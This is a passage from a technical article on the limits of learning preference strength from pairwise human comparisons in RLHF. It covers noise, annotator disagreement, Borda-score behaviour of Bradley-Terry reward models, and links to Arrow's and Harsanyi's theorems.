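The approach comes from econometrics, where researchers have worked on choice models with unknown links since the 1970s. Besides rich comparisons, Kallus assumes that the network can represent the best policy and that the randomness in people's choices has the same distribution for every prompt and response. The assumption about randomness matters most, because more varied comparisons can make up for not knowing the link's shape but not for a link that changes from prompt to prompt.

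### When almost everyone picks the same response

Even if the link between preference strength and choice frequency is known and the same everywhere, frequencies stop showing how strong a preference is once it is clear. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, one pair of responses differs only in an obvious spelling error, while another pairs accurate health information with dangerously wrong advice. People would pick the better response nearly 100% of the time in both cases, so the Bradley-Terry model would assign the two improvements about the same importance.

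In principle, the frequency of mistakes would still differ. With β = 1, a utility difference of 10 leads to about one mistake in 22,000 answers, and a difference of 100 to about one in 10⁴³. But even with a difference of 10, a researcher would need tens of thousands of answers about the same pair to expect one mistake.

Careless answers make the strength of a strong preference even harder to measure. If people answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, a difference of 5 already puts the frequency at 94.4%, close to the ceiling of 95%. If the true rate were 11%, the ceiling would be 94.5%. An error of one percentage point in the estimated rate of random answers therefore moves the ceiling by 0.5 points, almost as much as the 0.6 points between a difference of 5 and an infinite one.

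HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's set of human judgments, supports both the premise of the argument and the objection to it. Its annotators rate the strength of each preference from 1 to 3. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) compares each annotator's judgment with the others', using only pairs on which the others all preferred the same response. When the others' average strength was 1.5 or less, the annotator agreed with them 96.35% of the time. Agreement was 100% in both the middle range (1,864 judgments) and the top range (2,065 judgments).

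So people agree more when preferences are stronger. But agreement had already reached its ceiling for moderate preferences, so it could not distinguish them from strong ones. Converting these figures with the logistic link and β = 1 gives a utility difference of about 3.3 for weak preferences. For moderate and strong preferences, the data support only a lower limit of about 6.

All three percentages overstate agreement in the dataset as a whole, because the test includes only pairs on which the other annotators agreed. The test also compares different people, whereas the argument from inconsistency is about one person whose answers vary.

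### Can a reward model learn strength from single labels?

Most preference datasets do not contain repeated answers. Whitfill and Slocum point out that each pair of responses is typically compared only once, and a single answer gives a frequency of either 0% or 100%. Even datasets with several annotators per pair often provide only one answer for each. HelpSteer3 combines its annotators' judgments into one label, and of the 22,756 prompts that Khorasani and colleagues kept for training, 97% had only one pair of responses.

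A label of this kind, taken alone, implies an infinite utility difference, because raising the winner's score always makes the label more probable. Reward models avoid this result because they are fitted to many pairs together. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) presents the argument that ordinary training captures some preference strength implicitly, although it proposes a method for adding information about strength.

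The argument that a network can learn preference strength without repeated labels has two parts. Training minimizes cross-entropy, a loss that is lowest on average when the model predicts the true choice probabilities. A neural network is also a smooth function, so it gives similar scores to similar inputs. A dataset might contain 1,000 different medical questions, each with one accurate and one subtly wrong answer, and each labeled once. If annotators chose the accurate answer 980 times, a network that captured the similarity between these pairs would learn a win probability of about 98% and a reward difference of about 3.9.

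This is a good reply to the objection about single labels. Kaufmann and colleagues add that RLHF would probably not work as well as it does if the sizes of the learned differences were arbitrary. They also tested the claim on simulated choices, where the true utilities are known, by measuring how closely the sizes of the learned utility differences matched those of the true ones. A standard Bradley-Terry model scored clearly above zero in every setting.

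The simulations favored the model in one respect: all the simulated items came from one pool, so any item could be compared with any other. Preference data for language models never compare a response to one prompt with a response to another. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset comparing poems only with poems and code only with code gives no basis for comparing utilities across the two. They also describe the preference strength learned this way as indirect, often weak or noisy, and dependent on the model's assumptions.

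Pooling can also mislead when pairs look alike but differ in importance. A network trained on few examples of wrong vitamin doses and wrong blood thinner doses may represent the two similarly. If it pools them, it learns an average that is too high for one and too low for the other.

Most importantly, pooling can only recover choice probabilities. It replaces the repeated answers that Wang and colleagues require, but to convert the probabilities into utilities, a developer must still know how noisy people's choices are on each kind of prompt.

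### The same frequency from different noise

Economists who study discrete choice, meaning choice from a limited set of options, often picture a person as perceiving the utility of each option with some random error and picking whichever seems better at that moment. Khorasani and colleagues apply this picture to language models and let the typical size of the error, q(x), depend on the prompt:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{u(x,y_1)-u(x,y_2)}{q(x)}\right).$$

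This is the Bradley-Terry model with a separate sharpness, 1/q(x), for each prompt. The frequencies depend only on the ratio of the utility difference to the noise:

| Prompt | Utility difference | Noise scale | How often the better response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | 4 | 4 | 73% |
| Style question | 1 | 1 | 73% |

A reward model fitted with the same noise level for every comparison would assign both pairs a difference of 1, undervaluing the medical improvement by a factor of four. More labels would make the 73% estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

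Noise probably varies between prompts. Khorasani and colleagues mention unclear instructions as one cause. Annotators' expertise is probably another, because someone without medical training may hesitate over a question about drug doses but spot a typing error at once. In that case, the reward model would understate differences between responses on the prompts where those differences matter most.

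The effect doesn't have to be extreme to matter. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the example of a pair that simulated annotators label correctly 90% of the time. Doubling the noise lowers this to 75%, and so would halving the gap between the two options.

With this kind of noise, the choice probabilities again don't determine the multipliers behind the impossibility result. If we multiply both the utilities and the noise on each prompt x by a(x), the choice probabilities stay the same. With 1,000 prompts, 999 ratios between the multipliers are therefore unknown. Setting β to 1 for every prompt is then a substantive claim about which prompts matter.

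Researchers can remove the ambiguity only by adding an assumption or another kind of data. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), for example, estimates the weights a person gives to several kinds of reward and the noise in that person's choices. Scaling the weights and the noise together would leave the choices unchanged, so the method requires the weights to sum to one. This constraint fixes one overall unit but cannot fix a separate unit for each prompt.

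Khorasani and colleagues asked whether annotators' ratings of how strongly they prefer a response could separate noise from utility. This is possible if each rating corresponds to a known amount of utility and a prompt has several suitably linked comparisons. A single comparison of two distinct responses is never enough, but two comparisons of the same pair can be if their ratings differ. In their training data, only 12 HelpSteer3 prompts had suitable comparisons, and none did in HelpSteer2, an earlier dataset. They therefore trained a network to estimate a noise scale from features of the prompt, and they do not claim that this estimate is the true noise. Because the ratings could rarely separate noise from utility, their finding that annotators agree more on stronger preferences does not show whether those preferences involve larger utility differences or just less noise.

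### Close in quality, or hard to tell apart?

Noise can vary between pairs of responses to the same prompt as well as between prompts, because some differences are easier to notice than others. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close from those that are hard because the important difference is hidden. Annotators might split evenly between two equally good poems. They might also split evenly between a correct proof and one with a serious error on its third page, if they do not read that far. A Bradley-Terry model would treat both pairs as near ties.

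Xing's model comes from the theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of examining something more closely against the effort. The log-odds of choosing response i over response j are

$$\ell_{ij}=\eta_{ij}+\beta_{ij}\,(R_i-R_j).$$

R is the value a person would assign after considering everything relevant, and β_ij measures how much of the difference in value the person notices. The default η_ij covers tendencies unrelated to this value, such as choosing whichever response comes first or has the more familiar format.

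Xing proved in July 2026 that comparison probabilities alone cannot separate value, attention and defaults. For example, a response that wins 73% of the time has log-odds of about 1. It could be better by 100 with attention of 0.01, or better by 0.1 with attention of 10. It could also be worse by 3, with attention of 1 and a default of 4 in its favor. For any values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the data exactly.

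Ruling out defaults helps only a little, because any values that put the winner of each pair ahead of the loser will still fit the frequencies, given suitable levels of attention. Even exact frequencies would again be ordinal data, showing which response is better but not how much better.

Uneven attention can also make a standard reward model rank responses in the wrong order. In one of Xing's examples, response A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0, and the better response wins most comparisons in each pair. A beats B and C about 60% of the time each, while B beats C 88% of the time because the difference between them is easy to see. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 64%. Bradley-Terry scores follow these totals, so they rank B first.

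Collecting more labels is an inefficient way to compensate for low attention. Suppose a researcher knows the level of attention and knows that two responses differ in value by 1, and wants to find out which is better with at most a 5% chance of error. Xing's lower bound on the number of labels needed is 324 when attention is 0.1 and 32,400 when it is 0.01, and no number of labels is enough when attention is zero.

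If each model had a single score that determined its chances of winning, the log-odds around any loop of three or more models would add up to zero. Xing tested this on 15,001 real votes from Arena, covering 74 pairings of 32 models. The part of the pattern that no set of scores could explain was 4.2%, compared with an average of 2.5% from chance alone. A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

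The departure is real but small, and attention may not be the cause. The votes came from many people and prompts, and Xing notes that combining them can produce the same pattern. The theoretical result also allows attention and defaults to vary in any way from pair to pair. In practice they probably follow regularities, and measuring these would recover some of the lost information, but it would require data other than the choices.

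### What a method can do without knowing the link

A developer who cannot convert frequencies into utilities can use an algorithm that does not need the conversion. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, proposed one that estimates only which of two policies is better, not by how much. It makes a small random change to the network's parameters, and a judge then chooses the better overall of two batches of outputs, one from the old policy and one from the new. The algorithm repeats the comparison with fresh batches and takes a majority vote. If the new policy wins, the algorithm moves the parameters in the direction of the change. Otherwise, it moves them in the opposite direction.

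Zhang and Ying assume that the judge is more likely to choose a batch the higher its average reward is relative to the other batch's, but the algorithm does not require the exact relationship. They prove that the algorithm approaches a policy that no small change would noticeably improve, which is not necessarily the best policy overall. Some error remains however long training lasts, because the judge sees only a sample of each policy's outputs, but it shrinks as the batches grow. Detecting a difference half as large requires batches roughly four times the size.

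Large batches also let a judge weigh one prompt against another. In the example with one medical question and two everyday questions, model B wins a majority of the separate comparisons. A judge who saw all three of A's responses beside all three of B's could decide that B's dangerous medical error outweighs its two small gains in style, and choose A. The answer is still a single bit, but it expresses a preference between models rather than between two responses to one prompt.

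The method therefore avoids the impossibility result by asking the judge to make the tradeoff. This is much more work than comparing two responses, and Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to judge the average quality of a large batch accurately. Smaller batches are easier to judge, but the vote becomes a less reliable guide to which policy is better. At a batch size of one, the algorithm again just counts wins on single outputs.

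## What is lost when annotators disagree?

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem concerns a single developer whose labels all express the same preferences. Real datasets combine labels from many annotators with different preferences, and the reward model has no record of who gave which label. This makes it unclear which response counts as best, even on a single prompt.

A common answer is the response with the highest average utility across the population,

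$$\bar u(y)=\mathbb{E}_i\big[u_i(y)\big],$$

where u_i(y) is the utility of response y to person i. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, justify this kind of target with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If society's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, and society is indifferent whenever every member is, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities.

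*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to rank responses by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Adding 10 to one person's utility for every response leaves all of that person's choices unchanged, so preference data can't reveal the shift, and the ranking should not depend on it. A weighted sum meets this requirement because the shift adds the same amount to every response's total. Picking the response that is best for the worst-off person does not meet it, and neither does multiplying people's utilities together. Neither argument for a weighted sum requires equal weights. Shirali and colleagues use them as the natural default but accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

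### One win rate, two populations

Suppose that everyone follows the Bradley-Terry model with sharpness β = 1, and that we have unlimited comparisons between two responses, y and z. Two invented populations would produce the same data:

| Population | Advantage of y over z | How often y wins | Average advantage of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| United | 0.41 for everyone | 60% | 0.41 |
| Divided | 1.77 for 70% of people, −5.29 for 30% | 60% | −0.35 |

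In the divided population, the majority picks y 85% of the time and the minority picks it 0.5% of the time, so y wins 0.7 × 85% + 0.3 × 0.5% ≈ 60% of the time overall. But y's average advantage over z is 0.7 × 1.77 − 0.3 × 5.29 = −0.35, so z is better on average. A developer who sees only the 60% win rate cannot tell which population produced it.

The cause is the curved link function. Once a person clearly prefers z, disliking y even more barely changes that person's choices. If the minority's dislike grew from 5.29 to 50, the average advantage of y would fall from −0.35 to −13.8, but its win rate would fall by less than 0.2 percentage points. The data give the average of the choice probabilities, which in general differs from the choice probability at the average utility difference:

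$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[\sigma(u_i(y)-u_i(z))\big]\;\neq\;\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_i[u_i(y)-u_i(z)]\big).$$

In the divided population, the left side is 60% and the right side is 41%. The two sides would always match if the link were a straight line, but Halpern and colleagues note that any other link allows examples like this one. A straight line can work only over a limited range of utilities, since probabilities must stay between 0 and 1.

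*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. These high-income customers slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training therefore removes information that a minority of students need to work out how to pay for college.

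Pairwise votes don't record how strongly people prefer a response, so they can fail to show which response is better on average even when nobody answers in error. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof, annotators never make mistakes. In one population, half the people think response b is better than a by 3 and the other half think it is worse by 1. In a second population, half think b is better by 1 and the other half think it is worse by 3. Both populations split their votes evenly, but on average b is better by 1 in the first and worse by 1 in the second.

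The error can also be arbitrarily large. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, start with a population in which everyone prefers b to a by 0.69, so b wins two-thirds of the time. They then construct populations in which half the people prefer b by a much larger amount and the other half prefer a by at most 0.69. If the first half prefers b by 6.9, for example, b still wins two-thirds of the time, but its average advantage is 3.1. Raising the 6.9 further increases the average advantage without limit, and a small adjustment to the other half keeps the win rate exactly the same.

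### Would more labels help?

Shirali and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably rank responses by average utility from anonymous comparisons (Proposition 5.1). "Reliably" here means only that the algorithm beats random guessing by some fixed margin, given enough labels. The result holds for any continuous link function and any prompt with at least two responses and two types of user.

One of their proofs adds indifferent people to the divided population until they make up 99% of the total, then multiplies the utilities of the original 1% by 100. The average advantage of y is still −0.35, but y now wins 50.2% of comparisons. If the original people are one in 10,000 and their utilities are 10,000 times as large, y wins 50.002%. The same procedure also moves a population that favors y on average toward an even split. However many labels an algorithm uses, some populations that favor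 y on average and some that disfavor it will produce data that the algorithm cannot distinguish from coin flips.

This proof uses preferences 10,000 times as strong as the ones we started with, and one could fairly object that nobody has such preferences. If utilities have a known limit, the proof no longer works, and the limit also caps how much average utility a method can lose. But even unlimited labels cannot distinguish the united population from the divided one, and neither involves extreme utilities. Comparing more responses does not always help either. In another proof, Shirali and colleagues construct populations in which annotators split exactly 50–50 on every pair of responses, even though one response has the highest average utility.

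This result depends on the labels being anonymous, because labels that can't be linked to each other don't show how opinions vary. Even two labels known to come from the same person show something about that variation.

### People's scales and prompts' scales

When annotators disagree about a single prompt, their labels do not show how much one person's gain is worth relative to another's loss. This gap is separate from the one in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, where one person's labels cannot settle tradeoffs between prompts.

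Solving one problem doesn't solve the other. The clinic could know exactly how its patients' utilities compare on each prompt and still not know how to weigh a medical question against a question of style. It could also settle the weight of every prompt without knowing which of two answers its patients prefer on average. A company that trains one model for millions of users faces both problems.

The examples so far gave everyone the same β, which put people on a common scale. Even with this simplification, the average could not be recovered from the pooled labels. In practice, β probably differs between people, which causes the same ambiguity as noise that differs between prompts. Someone who always picks the same response may care a great deal or may just be decisive, and knowing who gave each label would not tell us which.

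### What the reward model measures instead

If the scores in a reward model are not average utilities, what are they? For a single prompt, there is an exact answer. Let D be the distribution that supplies the responses for comparison. The Borda score of a response is the share of comparisons it wins against alternatives drawn from D:

$$B(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\big].$$

Borda scores are named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who in the 18th century proposed a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks responses in the order of their Borda scores if it has unlimited data and can give each response any score.

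The proof is short. Write s(y) for the fitted score of response y. At the best fit, a small change to any one score does not improve the loss, so the derivative with respect to s(y) is zero. Working this out gives

$$B(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma(s(y)-s(z))\big].$$

The fit therefore matches each response's predicted share of wins to its actual share. The right side is the same increasing function of s(y) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score also gets a higher fitted score.

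According to Halpern and colleagues, Ernst Zermelo published the equation in 1929 in a paper on scoring tournaments, and several others, including Bradley and Terry, rediscovered it. These early versions assumed that the Bradley-Terry model had generated the data. A 2009 paper by Lowell Anderson and colleagues comes closest to the general form. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO follows the same order, so the higher a response's Borda score, the more training multiplies its starting probability.

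Ranking by Borda count is harmless when everyone has the same utilities and the same link, because it gives the same order as ranking by utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even when people disagree, the fit still ranks responses by average utility if opinions vary around the average in the same way for every response, and independently from one response to the next. That might be roughly true of small differences in taste, but it is unlikely to hold when one response takes a side on a divisive question and the other avoids it.

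Real reward models can make matters worse because one network scores every response, so the scores can't be set independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for reward models that score a response by a weighted sum of its fixed features, with learned weights. Such a model can score y below z even when every annotator prefers y. This could not happen if the scores were set independently, since y would then have the higher Borda score.

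### Why middling responses can win

A response can earn a high Borda score by being acceptable to many people without being anyone's strong favorite. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with summaries of three lengths and three equally large groups of users:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
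| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility but the highest Borda score. The first group gets 3 less utility from the medium summary than from the long one, which lowers its chance of choosing the medium summary from an even 50% to about 5%. The other two groups each get 1 more, which raises their chances from 50% to 73%. The two increases of 23 percentage points add up to slightly more than the one decrease of 45.

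The medium summary wins only 50.3% of comparisons against either rival, whereas without noise it would beat each by two votes to one. If all three lengths start out equally likely and the penalty weight λ is 1, the trained model writes medium summaries 34% of the time, while the best policy would write them 26% of the time. The error grows with a weaker penalty. At λ = 0.01, the trained model writes medium summaries 64% of the time, while the best policy would almost never write them.

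Such failures can occur even when a majority prefers the best response to each alternative. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, response a is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, response b is worth 3 to 90% of people and 1 to the rest, and response c is worth 2 to everyone. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and if people answer without error, the majority prefers the response with the higher average in every pair. But the Borda scores are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, so the fit ranks b first. This happens because b beats c 90% of the time, while a beats c only 60% of the time.

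Developers often reduce several annotators' answers to a majority label before training. Halpern and colleagues point out that the fitted model then ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote (the Copeland rule). This rule would rank *a* first in the last example, but using majority labels makes things worse for small groups with a lot at stake. Shirali and colleagues describe a response that 90% of people value 0.5 more than the alternative, while the other 10% find it offensive and value it 10.5 less. Its average value is 0.6 lower than the alternative's, but it wins 56% of individual comparisons. Majority labels would record it as winning every time.

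Whether this is a fault depends on what one wants from the model. A compromise that nobody strongly objects to has some appeal, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. But developers who fit a Bradley-Terry model rarely choose the Borda rule on purpose.

### How large is the effect in real training?

Shirali and colleagues tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on real prompts and responses labelled by simulated users, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A standard reward model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the users' average utility. Using only labels on which all three types of user agreed, with a suitably adjusted loss, raised this to 93.9%. The same change raised DPO's accuracy from 67.4% to 71.7%. Ignoring disagreement therefore lowered accuracy by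 about four percentage points, much less than in the theory's worst cases, and DPO made most of its errors for other reasons. The simulated users disagreed about length, but real users disagree about other things too.

Annotators can also disagree because they were given different instructions. Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset combines labels from annotators asked which response was more helpful with labels from annotators asked which was more harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each set of labels and on both together. They then measured how often each reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer.

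| Labels used in training | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model reflected a compromise that nobody had chosen. The figures do not show that using average utility would have produced a better one, because nobody knows how much utility these answers should have under each standard.

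Siththaranjan and colleagues also trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each response. The range is wider where the labels conflict, so a developer can use comparisons to detect conflicts between people or standards. Judging responses by the bottom of the range cut the jailbreak figure to 13.4% in one version, with helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%. The researchers' impossibility proof still applies to these models, so the middle of the range may not be the average utility.

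### The ranking depends on what else was in the sample

The average utility of a response has nothing to do with which other responses annotators happened to see. Its Borda score does, because D appears in the definition. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally large groups:

| Response | Utility to group A | Utility to group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
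| Second | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Third | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The second response is the best on average, and it narrowly beats the first when annotators compare the two directly. But the first beats the third 57% of the time, while the second beats it only 52% of the time. If the third response makes up 2% of the sample and the other two are equally common, the second has the highest Borda score. If the third makes up 4%, the first has the highest score, even though annotators' preferences are unchanged. Collecting more data with the same mix of responses would not reverse this result, because the calculation already uses exact probabilities.

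The amount of noise in people's answers can also change the ranking. When all three responses are equally common, the first ranks above the second at β = 1 but below it at β = 0.5.

Shirali and colleagues tested whether this happens with real opinions, using surveys by the Pew Research Center. In one question, 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The researchers split them into Republicans (45%), Democrats (48%) and people who leaned neither way or declined to answer (7%), and used a standard choice model to infer each group's utility for each answer. "Not too likely" had the highest Borda score, although it was only the second or third choice of every group. "Not at all likely", the Republicans' top choice, had the highest average utility. Shifting 20% of the sampling probability between answers was enough to change the Borda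 winner.

Across 1,519 questions from 19 surveys, changing how often each option appeared could alter the Borda ranking in 306 questions (20%) and the top option in 136 (9%). In half of those 306, a shift of less than 23% was enough to change the ranking.

These figures show that real disagreement can produce the effect, but they only roughly indicate how often it distorts a language model. Respondents chose one answer about themselves instead of comparing two, and the utilities come from a model that treats everyone in a political group alike. In the other 80% of questions, no change in the sampling would have altered the ranking.

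Language models also create uneven samples without anyone intending it. Asked the same thing many times, a model tends to return a few answers in many wordings, as Halpern and colleagues note, so one answer may appear in the data ten times and another once. Procaccia and colleagues show with a population of three types that a single copy can change the winner:

| Response | Type 1 (40%) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) | Borda points | Borda points after copying c |
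|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 2.3 | 0 | 4.6 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 0 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

The points are the sum of a response's win probabilities against every response in the set, counting 0.5 for itself. Response b beats c 64% of the time, while a beats it only 45% of the time. Adding a copy of c therefore helps b more than a, and b takes the lead. Average utility favors a throughout. (The majorities here form a cycle, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a.)

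The researchers found the same effect in a small experiment with the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original data gave descriptions of romance the highest average score. After the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, art scored highest. They chose this case to show the problem and do not claim that near-copies are common enough to cause it regularly.

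Exact copies are easy to merge, but paraphrases are not. Procaccia and colleagues instead weight each response by the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to it than to any other response in the data. A response and its paraphrase then split the weight that one of them would have had alone. With these weights, adding the copies in the Paris experiment barely changed the scores. The result still depends on how the developer measures the distance between two texts. The weighted fit also ranks responses by a weighted share of wins, which is no closer to an average utility than the unweighted share.

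## How does this relate to Arrow's theorem and other voting results?

A fitted reward model can reverse its ranking of two responses just because a third appears more often in the data. This breaks one of the conditions in the best-known result in voting theory, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow asked how to combine several people's rankings of some options into one collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that a rule for doing this might have to meet:

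- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings (unrestricted domain).
- The result is always a ranking from better to worse, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle (social ordering).
- If everyone prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y (unanimity, or weak Pareto).
- The collective ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two, not on what they think of a third option (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
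- No single person's preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants (non-dictatorship).

Arrow proved that with at least three options and at least two people, no rule meets all five. Majority voting on each pair, for example, can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. If three people rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The Borda count always gives a ranking but violates independence, which is why the mix of responses in the sample matters.

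Developers still face this problem even though they need only one model, not a ranking of all of them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a similar theorem holds for rules that pick a single winner. Choosing at random can help, because one such rule, the maximal lottery, satisfies a probabilistic version of Arrow's conditions, according to *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025).

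### Conflicting conditions or missing information?

Arrow's theorem shows that even when a voting rule has everyone's complete ranking, the theorem's conditions cannot all be satisfied at once. In Whitfill and Slocum's theorem, a single developer has a coherent preference over models, but comparisons of responses do not reveal it. They state in a footnote that this is not a social choice problem because it does not involve combining different people's preferences.

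With only one person, Arrow's problem disappears, because a rule can copy that person's ranking without overruling anyone else. Whitfill and Slocum's problem remains in full. If people could rank whole models directly, their problem would disappear, because a single developer's ranking would settle which model to choose. Arrow's problem would remain, because three developers ranking three models could still produce a cycle.

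Another difference is that Arrow's theorem needs at least three options, while Whitfill and Slocum's proof uses only two models. With two models, counting the prompts on which each one wins is a majority vote that satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, but it can still choose the model that the developer likes less.

### Treating prompts as voters

Nothing in Arrow's proof requires the voters to be people. Each prompt can be treated as a voter that ranks models by how good their responses to it are. In this invented example, one developer with entirely consistent preferences assigns values to the responses of three models:

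| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 10 | 5 | 0 | A-B-C |
| Prompt 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | B-C-A |
| Prompt 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | C-A-B |
| Total | 11 | 7 | 3 | A-B-C |

A beats B on two prompts, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. The majorities form the same cycle as before, although only one person made the judgments. The developer's preference has no cycle, because the totals put A first, then B, then C. The cycle comes from counting wins, which ignores how much each prompt matters.

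With the same rankings, any of the three models could be best. If prompt 2 mattered ten times as much, B would have the highest total, and if prompt 3 mattered that much instead, C would.

By Arrow's theorem, any rule that ranks three or more models from such data and meets the other four conditions must let a single prompt decide every comparison. These conditions are reasonable here. For example, A should rank above B if A gives the better response to every prompt, and C's responses should not affect whether A ranks above B. Developers therefore cannot avoid the need for weights by changing how they count wins.

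### Why strength of preference is not enough

Arrow allowed rules to use only rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The economist Amartya Sen extended the framework to utilities and showed in 1970 that Arrow's conclusion still holds if the rule can use the strength of each person's preferences but cannot compare strengths between people.

Suppose Ana values option x at 100 and y at 0, while Ben values x at 0 and y at 1. If their scales are not comparable, dividing all of Ana's numbers by 100 changes nothing meaningful, so it must not change the result. Ana would then value x at 1 and y at 0, the reverse of Ben's values. Any preference between two options, however strong, can be rescaled to 1 and 0 in this way. Independence prevents the rule from using a third option as a reference point, so it can use only the direction of each preference,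 and Arrow's theorem applies again.

The result changes if Ana's and Ben's utilities have a common unit. The total utility of x is then higher than that of y by 100 − 1 = 99. Changing the unit for both people multiplies this difference by a positive number, so x is still better. Adding a constant to all of one person's utilities does not change the difference.

| What the rule can use | Changes that must not affect the result | Can it rank options by total utility? |
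|---|---|---|
| Rankings | Any change to a person's utilities that keeps their order | No |
| Strength of each person's preferences | A separate multiplier and constant for each person | No |
| Strength of preferences in a common unit | One multiplier for everyone and a separate constant for each person | Yes |

If we replace people with prompts, the second row describes what a developer's preferences between responses don't determine, even when we know how strong those preferences are. The third row describes what preferences between whole models don't determine. The common scale across prompts that Whitfill and Slocum need therefore has the same mathematical form as the common unit that lets utilitarians add up different people's utilities.

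Another way to get a ranking is to give up independence. For example, one could rescale the values of the responses to each prompt so that the worst is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, then add up each model's results. This always gives a ranking, but it may not match the developer's own. In the earlier example of the clinic and the publisher, each model would score 1 on one prompt and 0 on the other, so the models would tie for both developers, although the clinic strongly prefers model A.

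A common unit does not allow every rule, either, because a rule that favors the worst-off person has to compare how well off people are, not just how much they gain. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, notes that economists have long seen comparisons between people as an escape from Arrow's theorem. But he argues that even when both gains and levels of well-being are comparable, the available rules must leave out a range of questions about distribution.

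The missing unit for comparing gains and losses is easier to find across prompts than across people. A developer who chooses between whole models reveals how much a gain on one prompt is worth relative to a loss on another. But Ana's choices between options for herself don't show how her utility compares with Ben's. Comparing the two requires a further assumption or an ethical judgment.

### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves open

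John Harsanyi's theorem, which supports adding up people's utilities, does not supply the missing unit. It implies that the social value of an option y must have the form

$$W(y)=\sum_i w_i\,u_i(y)+c,$$

where uᵢ is person i's utility, wᵢ is that person's weight and c is a constant. The theorem does not fix the weights. They also have no meaning until someone chooses a scale for each person's utility, because multiplying Ana's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves W unchanged. Even "equal weights" can therefore mean different things on different scales.

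Harsanyi's result is compatible with Arrow's theorem because the two concern different questions. Arrow looked for a rule that would work for every possible set of individual rankings and meet conditions linking its results from one set to another. Harsanyi took one set of individual utilities and one coherent social preference, and worked out how they must be related. Someone who knew the social preference could calculate the weights for any chosen utility scales, but individual preferences alone do not determine them.

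When we aggregate over prompts, the developer's preference over models serves as the social preference. Once we fix a scale for each prompt, this preference implies a weight for each one. The weights are facts about what the developer wants, so we could learn them by asking more questions. When we aggregate over people, someone has to decide what the social preference should be.

### Arrow's theorem and human feedback

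Real preference data usually come from many annotators, so Arrow's theorem also applies in its original form. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, concluded that in RLHF, any rule that combines annotators' rankings and satisfies the theorem's other conditions must give one annotator all the power. The conditions conflict with each other, so the problem would remain even if the developer knew every annotator's full ranking.

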